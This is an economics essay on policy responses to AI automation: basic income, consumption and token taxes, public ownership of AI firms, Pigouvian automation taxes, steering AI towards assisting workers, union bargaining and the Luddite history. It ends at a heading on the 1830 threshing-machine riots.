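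Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They didn't get better jobs, and the trial found no significant effect on earning degrees or starting businesses. They felt better in the first year, but by the second their well-being had returned to the comparison group's level. But *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the same trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

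Smaller payments had less effect on work. Vivalt and colleagues cite a programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month, and another that paid new mothers $333 a month. Neither had a detectable effect on employment.

If the economy needs every worker, losing one or two hours of work a week is a real drawback of basic income, but it hardly matters if machines can do the work. The usual objection, that people will work less, therefore gets weaker as automation advances. The trial also gives no reason to think that unearned money ruins people's lives.

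But the trial tested something very different from life after work. Its participants received $12,000 on top of their ordinary income, whereas people displaced by machines would receive it instead of wages. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to stay employed that a permanent income would remove. The effects on earnings grew over those three years, so the trend matters as well as the size. And payments to 1,000 people scattered over 19 counties can't push up rents, while payments to a whole country might.

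Participants didn't have to pay for the trial through their taxes either. In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, Landry (2024) singles out financing as a decision that governments have to make but pilot studies can avoid.

### What a basic income would cost

Paying each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion. The federal government collects around $5.2 trillion in taxes from an economy of about $30 trillion, so it would need to raise over 60% more unless the payment replaced other spending.

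To see what automation would do to this sum, assume that 60% of income comes from work, and that the government takes 20% of income from work and about 13% of all other income. These round numbers give roughly the right total. In the second column below, the labour share falls to 20% while output stays the same. In the third, the labour share also falls to 20%, but output doubles.

| Trillions of dollars a year | Today | Labour share 20%, same output | Labour share 20%, double output |
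|---|---|---|---|
| Income from work | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Other income | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Revenue at today's tax rates | 5.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Cost of what taxes now pay for | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Cost of basic income | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Shortfall | 3.2 | 4.0 | None |

Today, an additional 18% tax on wages would cover the shortfall. Someone who earned about $67,000 would break even, paying $12,000 more in tax and getting the same amount back as basic income. Those who earned more would lose and those who earned less would gain. This is a big tax rise, but it is at least imaginable.

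With the smaller labour share, the same approach fails because the government would have to take 87% of wages to close the gap, and many of the remaining workers would surely quit. It could instead close the gap by raising the tax on other income from 13% to 30%. The country is as rich as before, but most of the money has moved to people whom the government taxes lightly.

A formula from Korinek and a fellow economist, Lee Lockwood, describes the limit. As *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, quotes it, the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of output is

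(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when capital gets 40% of income, 18% when it gets 80%, and just under 5% when it gets 95%. No labour tax could then pay for a basic income of this size, let alone for schools and pensions.

The outcome in the last column of the table looks much better, since growth pays for everything without any rise in tax rates, but it makes the policy look better than it is. Hospitals and schools would probably cost more in a richer country, and $12,000 would be only about 5% of average income per adult, compared with 11% now. If rents rose with the economy, recipients could be poor even though the economy had grown.

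Some doubt that the tax base is in danger. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that displaced workers are unlikely to leave the labour market permanently, so a dramatic and lasting fall in the labour share is very unlikely. If so, wage insurance may be enough, with no need to replace the tax system. But a government loses much less by preparing for a fall that never happens than by failing to prepare for one that does.

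### Finding something else to tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend moving towards taxes on consumption. Someone who lives on dividends pays no tax on wages, but does pay a consumption tax when they buy things. If they buy $400,000 of goods a year before tax and the tax adds 25% to prices, they pay $100,000 in tax. People on basic income pay the tax too. They would need $15,000 to buy what $12,000 bought before, so the basic income has to be set higher to cover the tax.

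They would also tax *rents*, meaning returns above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Suppose a company would build a data centre for a return of 7% but earns 20% because it owns the only good site. Taxing the extra 13 percentage points wouldn't stop it from building, whereas a heavy tax on the first 7% might. Land is the clearest example. A land tax raises limited revenue today, but it would bring in more if competition from machines made land more valuable.

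Taxes on AI itself are harder to get right. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes, and governments could tax them much as they tax fuel. Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax makes sense while humans still do most of the consuming, but only on purchases by final customers. A tax on a family's chatbot works like a sales tax, while a tax on the AI a factory uses raises the cost of making its products. They object to taxing compute for the same reason. It would discourage people from building the machines whose proceeds are meant to be shared.

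*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) is more favourable to taxing AI. In its model, a tax becomes the best policy once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. The tax would still have practical problems. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics of the older "robot tax" found it hard to define, administer and justify, and a token is only a little easier to define than a robot.

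American legislators are already trying to share the proceeds of automation. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposed excise tax that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. The tax is meant to fund new work, unlike the taxes other campaigners want, which are meant to slow automation down.

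Even a consumption tax would fail in Korinek and Lockwood's most extreme scenario, where AI systems use most resources to build more AI and people consume only a small part of what the economy makes. The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4% a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow for later.

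### Owning a share of the machines

A government could make everybody an owner instead of taxing the owners every year. A sovereign wealth fund holds shares on the public's behalf and can pay out the returns, while "universal basic capital" would give people shares of their own. Alaska's fund, built on oil money, paid each resident $1,606 in 2019.

A fund that paid every American adult $12,000 a year from a 4% return would need about $81 trillion, or 2.7 years of the country's output. A public stake of $2 trillion would pay each adult only about $300 a year, but if AI made that stake 40 times more valuable, it would pay roughly $12,000. Ownership therefore works best as insurance, because it pays little if AI disappoints and people keep their jobs, and a great deal if AI takes over the economy. This insurance depends on the public buying in early and owning the firms that succeed.

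CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* gives another reason to spread assets as well as income. A family that loses a salary for years may spend its savings, draw on its retirement accounts and put off buying a home, so it loses future wealth as well as current pay. A monthly payment may cover the groceries without restoring that wealth.

The American government considered public ownership of AI companies in 2026. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported in June that President Donald Trump was preparing to host leaders of top AI firms to discuss government equity stakes in their companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund, with a one-time 50% tax on AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren preferred higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres.

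A stake by itself pays households nothing. The Treasury could spend the dividends on anything, so a plan to share the proceeds also needs a rule about who gets them. Companies can't avoid a one-time tax by producing less, as long as investors believe it will happen only once. If investors expect a second one, they will put less money into the next AI company. Companies could also make voluntary promises, known as windfall clauses, to share exceptional profits. These cost taxpayers nothing, but they depend on firms making the promise before they know how much it will cost them.

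Any of these plans could also fail politically. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that innovators might use their growing wealth to resist redistribution, and people who no longer work may have little power to stop them.

### Would people miss their jobs?

Work gives many people status, company and a reason to get up, and a monthly payment doesn't replace these. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali makes this objection to the usual remedies of retraining and compensation. Natali wants displaced workers to own the capital that replaced them, so that they stay "in the game".

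Owning shares in the company would give displaced workers income and perhaps some say over how it is run, but it is less clear that ownership would restore the identity they drew from their work. A programmer who took pride in solving hard problems may get little satisfaction from owning shares in the firm whose software now solves them.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest subsidising jobs if people value work for its own sake. A care home might be willing to pay $8 an hour for human company when machines do the nursing, and the government could add $12. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calculates that, in the short run, an AI tax reduces inequality more if the government pays out the revenue as basic income than if it subsidises labour with it. A subsidy also doesn't help people who can't work.

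People also don't need a subsidy to do something they already enjoy. Korinek and Lockwood cite an earlier finding by Korinek and Juelfs that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account. Someone might quit a dull job, for example, without realising how much they would miss their colleagues. If people judge these benefits well, an unconditional payment lets them choose for themselves whether to work.

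Korinek and Stiglitz also point out that most people manage to find a meaningful life after they retire. That is encouraging, but retirees have usually had a career first, and few people think less of them for stopping. A 22-year-old who has never had a job is in a different position. The OpenResearch trial can't show whether someone like that would do as well as retirees, because most recipients kept working and lived among people who did. For now, a basic income combined with some voluntary, subsidised jobs seems better than making everyone work for their payment.

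### Countries that own no AI

Sanders bases his bill on the idea that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, yet his fund would be American. Most plans for sharing the proceeds are also limited to one country. If an American company's AI replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the workers lose their wages while the profits arise in the United States, where the Philippine government can't easily tax them.

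Korinek and Stiglitz recognise the problem in the case of trade. When one country opens its markets, prices change for all the others, and only payments between countries can ensure that none loses. The same reasoning applies to AI, but there is no world government to collect and distribute the money, and voters who resist paying their own unemployed are unlikely to be more generous to foreigners.

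Poorer countries could collect some of the proceeds themselves. A consumption tax applies where the customer is, so the Philippines could tax the AI services that Filipinos buy, whoever owns the AI. Suppose a country loses $30 billion a year in wages from office work for foreign clients and then spends $10 billion a year on imported AI services. A 15% tax would raise $1.5 billion, a twentieth of the lost wages. The country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies through a wealth fund, but the returns would be small if it had little to invest.

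Cheap AI doctors and tutors might still make people in such a country better off on balance, even without any transfer. But that depends on people keeping enough income to pay for food and rent, and those most at risk of losing it are the ones whose work AI now does for less.

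## The case for slowing or redirecting automation

Sharing the proceeds of automation leaves firms free to decide how much to automate. Some economists think firms automate too much or too fast, and that a country could be better off if its government slowed them down. A firm that replaces a worker counts the wages it saves but has little reason to count the costs to other people.

Economists call such a cost an **externality**, a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the person making the decision doesn't take it into account. The standard remedy is a **Pigouvian tax**, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm an activity does to others. If every tonne of paint a factory makes does $50 of damage to a river, the factory pays $50 a tonne and stops making paint that isn't worth the damage.

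Economists disagree about whether an automation tax should correct for lost sales at other firms, hardship while people look for new work, or inequality. Others care more about what kind of AI firms use than how much they automate, and want developers to build tools that make workers more valuable.

### How firms could automate away their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. When a supermarket replaces its cashiers, it keeps everything it saves on wages but loses only part of what the cashiers stop spending. Rival shops lose the rest. Every supermarket has the same incentive, so together they can lose more customers than any of them intended.

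The model has N identical firms in one industry. Each firm chooses the share of its tasks to automate, *a*, and weighs three things:

- **The saving per task, s.** This is the wage minus the cost of having AI do the task.
- **The cost of installation.** The easiest tasks come first and each further task is harder to automate, so the next one costs k × a to install, where k measures the friction.
- **The lost demand per task, ℓ.** This is the wage, times the share of it that displaced workers do not recover, times the share of income that workers spend on the industry's goods.

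Suppose a worker is paid 1 for a task that AI can do for 0.30, saving s = 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay through new jobs or benefits, so they lose 0.70. Workers spend half their income in the industry, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = 0.35. The friction k is 1.

Customers spread their spending evenly, so a firm bears only ℓ/N of the demand it destroys. It goes on automating until the saving on the next task equals the installation cost plus its own lost sales:

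s = ka + ℓ/N, which gives a = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

s = ka + ℓ, which gives a = (s − ℓ) / k

With five firms, each one loses 0.07 in sales per task and automates 63% of its tasks. If they decided together, they would automate 35%. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms, N. A monopolist would automate 35% because it has no rivals to bear the loss, two firms would each automate about 53%, and a hundred would each automate almost 70%.

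The table shows why a firm doesn't limit automation on its own. It gives the change in a firm's profit per task, compared with no automation anywhere, as a percentage of the wage.

| | The four rivals automate 35% | The four rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| This firm automates 63% | +10.0 | +2.2 |

Each firm earns more by automating 63%, whatever its rivals do. But when all five firms do so, each gains 2.2 instead of 6.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. A promise to hold back would not last, because each firm would profit from breaking it and the others could not easily tell if it had.

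A Pigouvian tax of 0.28 per automated task (0.35 − 0.07) makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. The firm then stops automating at 35% (0.70 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35). If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each gains the full 6.1. The tax nearly doubles the cost of an automated task, from 0.30 to 0.58.

The 35% target is the best level for owners, without counting the effect on workers. Workers' total income falls by about 44% when firms automate 63% of tasks, and still falls by about 25% at the target. A government that also cared about workers would set a higher tax.

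### Why basic income and profit taxes leave the incentive alone

A basic income gives people more to spend, so it raises every firm's sales, but the increase is the same however much a firm automates. If it added 10 to each number in the table, the firm would still earn more by choosing 63%. A 25% tax on profits would take a quarter of the profit from each choice, so it would not change the order of the choices either.

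Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that basic income would still raise living standards. Their result applies to an equal payment to everyone out of general revenue. They think a basic income funded from profits becomes the right policy once machines have replaced nearly all workers, because by then the race to automate is over.

Payments to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, do affect the result because they replace lost spending. If displaced workers recovered 70% of their pay instead of 30%, ℓ would fall to 0.15. The five firms would then automate 67% of tasks, slightly more than before, but the joint optimum would rise to 55%, so the excess would shrink from 28 percentage points to 12.

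Giving workers shares in their employers does less. The firms would still automate 61% of tasks if workers received half of all profits, and 58% if workers received all of them. A supermarket's workers spend most of their dividends elsewhere, so the supermarket still doesn't bear most of the damage it causes.

### Does the lost spending come back?

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, the five firms would still automate 58% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 35%. At 58%, automating the next task saves a firm only 0.12 after installation, so its owner has little extra to spend, while the displaced worker loses 0.70. But the model also assumes that none of the money firms pay for AI and its installation returns as consumer spending, when in reality some of it goes to electricians and engineers, who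 are consumers too.

The model also has only one industry. If supermarket owners spend their extra profits on yachts, boatyards hire more people, and those people need food. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that mass-market firms can't quickly switch to luxury goods, and that layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. Their reply explains why supermarkets might suffer but doesn't show that the whole economy would.

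Reinstatement would weaken or reverse the result. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, firms would automate the right amount. If they moved to jobs that paid 20% more, the five firms would automate 72% of tasks when 80% would be best, so the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting earnings losses in the past. But studies of displaced workers leave out the other people growing firms hired, so total wages may have held up better.

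Falling wages would not fix the problem unless they fell almost to the cost of the AI. Better AI would make it worse by giving firms another reason to automate. A firm with more productive machines than its rivals can take their customers, but when every firm automates, none gains market share.

A more serious weakness is how the model measures loss. In its basic version, firms make and sell the same quantity of goods however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers the price. Customers benefit from cheaper goods, but the model leaves that benefit out because it only adds up wages and profits in money. With the numbers above, a government that valued a worker's dollar at least half as much as an owner's would ban automation altogether, which is an odd conclusion when the machine does the same work for less than a third of the cost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure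 understates what people can consume when AI also raises output.

Interest rates could also bring the spending back. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, who save more of it, so total saving rises. Interest rates then tend to fall, which encourages other people to borrow and invest until total demand recovers. In that case automation redistributes spending without reducing it, and the argument for a tax fails. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but argue that spending is still lost when rates are near zero and can't fall further, or when displaced workers can't borrow. However, their model includes neither saving nor interest rates.

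In a numerical example from *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, workers buy less, firms see no reason to invest, and output ends up about 7% lower. If the central bank keeps everyone employed instead, firms invest heavily and output eventually rises by the full 10%. Workers consume less at first, but more than before once firms have built enough new equipment.

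The central bank could still struggle to keep everyone employed. Real wages have to fall at first, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may drop below zero. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but because of these difficulties they recommend subsidies for employment or lower taxes on labour, which raise demand and reduce employers' costs at the same time.

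The evidence from 2026 looks more like a boom. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, find that a new technology first raises inflation, because firms spend on adopting it before it makes them more productive. In their data on loans from large American banks, credit for investment has grown about 6% more since early 2023 for firms in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage points more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that business investment contributed more than consumer spending to American growth in early 2026, and treat this as an early sign of strain, but an investment boom would produce the same pattern.

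Layoffs blamed on AI are also too few so far to test the theory. American employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and attributed roughly 55,000 of them to AI. The clearest sign of the trap would be profits falling during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support. Until that happens, the risk of lost demand is a better reason for governments to prepare for a slump than to impose a heavy tax now.

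### Three other reasons to tax automation

Even in good times, it is a problem that displaced workers cannot borrow. Suppose a translator who earns $50,000 loses her job, lives on $20,000 a year for two years while she retrains, and then earns $45,000. She would borrow against her later pay, but no bank will lend to her, so an extra $1,000 is worth far more to her while she retrains than it would be five years later.

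*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) shows that firms automate too fast when displaced workers lack the savings to wait for the benefits. Much of the benefit comes only after those workers have moved to jobs where they produce more, and shareholders have enough savings to wait that long. Slower automation reduces the total value of output over time, but it lets people consume more in the early years, when displaced workers most need the money.

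In their quantitative model, the best policy at least halves the speed of automation. The benefit is equivalent to about 4% more consumption, or about 6% if the government also values a more equal distribution. Giving each displaced worker $10,000 achieves less, because the money doesn't solve their borrowing problem for long. Combining payments with a tax on automation works best, and the government should end the tax once workers have moved to new jobs.

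Inequality can justify a tax on robots even if automation wastes nothing. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, 2023) assumes that a government can tax income but can't compensate each displaced worker exactly. A robot tax directly protects the wages of lower-paid workers, so the government can rely less on high income taxes, which discourage work. The paper's estimates of the best rate range from 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, and that rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises.

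In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue for a temporary tax on robots to support the wages of routine workers who are too old to retrain. A 55-year-old who has done routine work for thirty years can't easily start again, while a 20-year-old can choose an occupation with robots in mind. The tax should shrink as the older workers retire and then end, because a permanent tax would only encourage young people to train for routine jobs.

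| Reason for the tax | Best size | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lost demand (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas) | 28% of the wage per task in the example above | Until displaced workers recover their full pay |
| Borrowing limits (Beraja and Zorzi) | Enough to at least halve the speed of automation | While displaced workers change jobs |
| Inequality (Costinot and Werning) | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | No fixed end, but may shrink as automation spreads |
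| Workers too old to retrain (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) | Declines over time | Until those workers retire |

The sizes in the table are hard to compare because they use different units, and the 28% comes from illustrative numbers. But the two arguments based on job changes and retirement support a temporary tax, since both depend on displaced workers, or at least the next generation, finding other work.

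AI that keeps learning new tasks would undermine both arguments. Young people might train for an occupation only to see AI take it over, so there would always be another group too old to retrain, and the tax might never end. The borrowing argument would weaken. If the translator's pay will never recover, she has no higher future income to borrow against, and slower automation would only postpone her loss. She would need permanent support instead.

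### A tax system that already favours machines

Governments also influence automation through existing taxes. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax on labour in the United States at 25.5% and the tax on software and equipment at 5%. The labour figure includes income tax, payroll taxes and benefits such as employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance.

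As a simplified example, suppose these taxes are added to the price. A worker who costs $100 before tax then costs an employer $125.50, while a machine that costs $115 before tax costs $120.75. The employer buys the machine, although it costs $15 more before tax. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that the tax code has led firms to automate work in this way, even where machines have little or no advantage over people.

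Of the ways to slow automation, removing this bias is the easiest to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate lost demand or decide how much inequality is acceptable. A government can do it by cutting taxes on labour or raising taxes on machines. Cutting labour taxes also fits Korinek and Lockwood's advice to rely more on consumption taxes. But equal treatment would still let firms replace people whenever machines were cheaper without a tax advantage, so it would protect fewer jobs as AI improved.

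### Steering AI towards assisting workers

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that developers put too much effort into AI that imitates people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if its conversation seems human. A machine that can do a worker's job makes the worker replaceable, which shifts bargaining power to the machine's owner. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people without economic power may also lack the political power to change their situation. If AI instead helps people do things they couldn't do before, owners still need them, so they keep their bargaining power.

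Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation limits what an economy can achieve. If machines had taken over every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of cheap pots and tunics, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from making new things rather than making the old ones with less labour.

Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Suppose software that costs $19 an hour replaces a worker who earns $20. The worker loses $20 and the firm gains only $1, too little to compensate the worker. If the software cost $5 an hour, the firm would gain $15 that it could share. A tax of $2 an hour on the software would stop the first replacement but not the second. So even a small tax could prevent a good deal of harm with little loss of wealth, although it might barely affect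 a firm that uses a lot of labour for each hour of computing.

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments can help poor workers by encouraging inventions that increase demand for their labour. This steering is most useful when redistribution is costly or weak. As machines make labour less valuable, steering first becomes more important, but eventually it can no longer keep wages high enough, and governments should concentrate on redistribution. For anyone who expects AGI, steering is therefore a policy for the years before it arrives.

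The main practical objection is that officials can't tell automation that assists workers from automation that replaces them. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, repeats David Autor's example of medical AI that could help a nurse practitioner diagnose and treat many more illnesses. The same software assists the nurse and takes some work from doctors. If cheaper care attracts enough new patients, both may be busier. The effect on jobs depends on how many more patients come, which no official could know by inspecting the software.

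A coding assistant can also both help workers and replace them. If it lets one engineer do the work of five, it helps that engineer but may replace the other four, unless customers want five times as much software. AI developers now sell general-purpose models that can be used either way, so employers often decide which, long after the model is built.

Governments can steer automation without classifying every product. They can stop taxing workers more than machines, pay for research on tools for teachers and nurses, and buy such tools for public schools and hospitals. If officials choose badly, they waste some money, whereas a mistaken ban could deprive people of a useful product. But these measures are weaker than a tax or a ban. Buying software that helps nurses in a public hospital does little to stop a bank from replacing its clerks.

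### Choosing what to tax

Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea has already reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada has introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites research suggesting that the Korean policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

In the United States, most new proposals in 2026 would tax AI companies or the resources they use, not the replacement of workers. Virginia's legislators approved what seems to be the country's first tax tied directly to the electricity that data centres use. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit or attach conditions to their incentives for data centres. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms contribute to an AI Horizon Fund, which would pay for support for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. As *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out, Congress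 can pass tax bills with a simple majority, so a tax could pass when other AI bills stall.

A tax on electricity is easy to collect because utilities already meter electricity use. But the tax encourages data centres to save power, which may not help a clerk whose employer uses AI more efficiently. Deciding which electricity counts as used for AI can also be hard. For example, a search engine uses power to answer queries, and the results may later help to train a model.

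Rajan prefers a tax on the AI tokens that firms use. Employers pay social security contributions for every worker but not for AI, and a token tax would reduce the cost advantage this gives AI. He would set the tax low and raise it gradually as governments learned how firms respond. He would also give firms a tax credit for training their workers. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year the worker stayed employed, even if the worker moved to another employer. That would give firms a reason to teach skills that other employers want too.

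A token tax is easier to collect than a tax on each automated task, but it falls on tools that assist workers as well as those that replace them. A nurse who consults a model all day might generate more tax than a program that has replaced a receptionist. A low rate would limit the damage, but a rate as high as the one in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' example could discourage the assistive tools that supporters of steering want.

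The alternative is to tax firms according to what happens to their workers. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, proposes an automation tax in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All…* (2026). Firms could avoid it by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. If AI lets staff do five days' work in four, a firm could dismiss a fifth of them or give everyone an extra day off each week, and the tax would make the second option more attractive.

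Officials could check working hours fairly easily from payroll records. Checking whether a firm cut its prices because of the tax would be much harder, since it might have cut them anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could also use each firm's payroll, AI purchases and compulsory reports to estimate how much it automates.

New firms would be the hardest to tax. Rajan imagines a woman who starts a driftwood furniture business because AI can do her accounts and build her website. She hasn't dismissed anyone, and without AI the business might not exist. But a large AI-run firm that never hired people could take customers from one that employs hundreds, and a tax on layoffs would fall only on the older firm. To tax the new firm, authorities would have to estimate how many people it would have employed without AI, and too high an estimate would discourage new businesses.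 If they left new firms untaxed, existing firms could avoid the tax by moving their work to new companies without staff, or to another country.

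## Workers' resistance to machines: the case and the record

Taxes and subsidies leave workers waiting for a government to act. Trade unions want employers to negotiate with workers before bringing in new machines. Some workers have gone further by striking, breaking machines or campaigning for laws that reserve jobs for people. These disputes go back more than two centuries, so there is a long record of what workers demanded, what they won and how long their gains lasted.

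### Why bargain before the machines arrive?

Labour argues first that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that harm them. A shareholder can vote on a merger that might cost her a little money, while a clerk can lose her whole income through a decision that nobody discussed with her.

Markets don't make the winners from automation compensate the losers, but workers sometimes can while the employer still needs their labour. Suppose a port pays 100 crane operators $100,000 each a year. New cranes costing $2 million a year would let 50 operators do the same work, saving the port $3 million a year overall. Before the cranes arrive, all 100 operators can strike. If a strike costs the port $1 million a day, three days would wipe out a year's savings. The port would do better to keep 20 of the 50 surplus operators in other jobs, which would cost $2 million a year and still leave it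 $1 million a year ahead.

Once the 50 workers have gone, they can no longer strike. Their former colleagues could strike for them, but would risk their own pay.

A bargain can also cover things money doesn't replace. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) points out that early industrial workers wanted to keep their freedom and dignity as well as their wages. Workers often know more than managers about how a new tool will change a job, so they can ask for protections that legislators wouldn't think of.

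The weakness of this case is that unions bargain for their members. The port and its operators could agree to keep all current workers and not replace them when they retire. The young people who would have had those jobs and the customers who pay for the deal get no vote on it.

### Giving more workers a seat at the table

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. Membership has fallen from about a third of the workforce in the 1950s to about a tenth, according to *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026). Supporters of bargaining therefore want to make it easier to join or form a union.

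The Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* in November 2026 with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation. The paper argues that workers need more power because the labour market already favours employers. It notes that unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, and it urges Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act. According to the Center for American Progress, that bill would increase the penalties for employers who obstruct unions.

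The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) explains why general bargaining rights might work better than rules about particular technologies. A law written for one kind of software can soon be out of date, but a union can bargain over a new tool whenever its contract comes up for renewal. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* cites Deutsche Telekom in Germany as a case where bargaining helped steer AI towards complementing employees' skills. The example is encouraging, but it comes from a single company in a country where workers have much stronger rights than in the United States.

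Hertel-Fernandez proposes rebuilding unions through unemployment benefits. Under his "Solidarity Insurance", workers could choose between their state's unemployment fund and one run by a union or another certified workers' organisation. The fund would pay benefits, help people find jobs and arrange retraining. Employers, workers and federal subsidies would finance it, and the money would go to the fund each worker chose. People would then have a reason to deal with a union even if their workplace had none.

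The plan is his own, but he sees a precedent for its aims in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a union federation that faced an earlier wave of automation about 75 years ago. The CIO wanted influence over "the manner in which technological change is introduced", a share of the gains, and protection for people who lost their jobs. It said it had never tried to stop technical progress.

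The Center for Shared AI Prosperity published the proposal, and in its poll at least half of voters supported the plan after hearing arguments on both sides. But the plan would be expensive if unions attracted the workers most exposed to AI. Suppose a fund collects $500 a year per worker and pays $10,000 to each person who loses a job. It breaks even if 5% of its members claim in a year. If 15% do, it needs $1,500 per worker. Hertel-Fernandez wants states to transfer enough money to cover the benefits, so everyone else would make up the difference. The fund also gives workers no direct say over AI, which they would gain only if enough of them later joined unions and won contracts.

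### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Nottinghamshire stocking knitters who began the Luddite attacks in 1811 already worked on machines, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology. Randall (2006) explains in *‘Engines of Mischief’* that most of them rented their knitting frames and worked for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. The knitters wanted their old piece rates back and an end to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth, which women and apprentices could produce on wide frames with little training.

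In early 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold disabled the frames that made cut-ups by removing a few wires, which did no lasting damage. They left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. The hosiers refused to compromise, and on 11 March a crowd broke at least 50 frames. Two weeks later, a meeting of hosiers recommended that the trade pay the old prices.

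The agreement seems to have lasted the summer, but it broke down in the autumn, when business got worse and nobody could force every hosier to keep to it. A hosier who cut his rates could undersell those who paid the agreed price, so each had a reason to break the deal, much like the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model. Further concessions in November and December failed in the same way.

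The knitters went back to breaking frames, and Parliament made it a capital offence. They then petitioned for a law to regulate the trade, which could have bound every hosier, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July 1812.

In Yorkshire, the Luddites objected to the machines themselves. Croppers, who finished woollen cloth with large hand shears, wanted mill owners to take down the shearing frames that would destroy their trade. Around Leeds, most frames outside the largest mills were out of action within a fortnight, smashed by croppers or disabled by their owners. But armed defenders drove the croppers away from a large mill at Rawfolds, and some croppers later murdered another mill owner. Hobsbawm notes that the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Robert Skidelsky writes in Project Syndicate (2014) that the courts hanged or transported more than a hundred Luddites.

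Isolated attacks continued until 1816, when men wrecked John Heathcoat's lace mill in Leicestershire. EBSCO suggests that competition between mill owners may have contributed to the attack. Heathcoat moved his business to Devon after the attack, so the area lost the jobs the mill had provided.

An earlier campaign was more successful, delaying similar machines by roughly a dozen years. In 1802, shearmen in Wiltshire burned hayricks and mills to keep the machines out. Hobsbawm cites an 1816 petition complaining that Trowbridge had had none during the war with France, but that their number was now growing every day.

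### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

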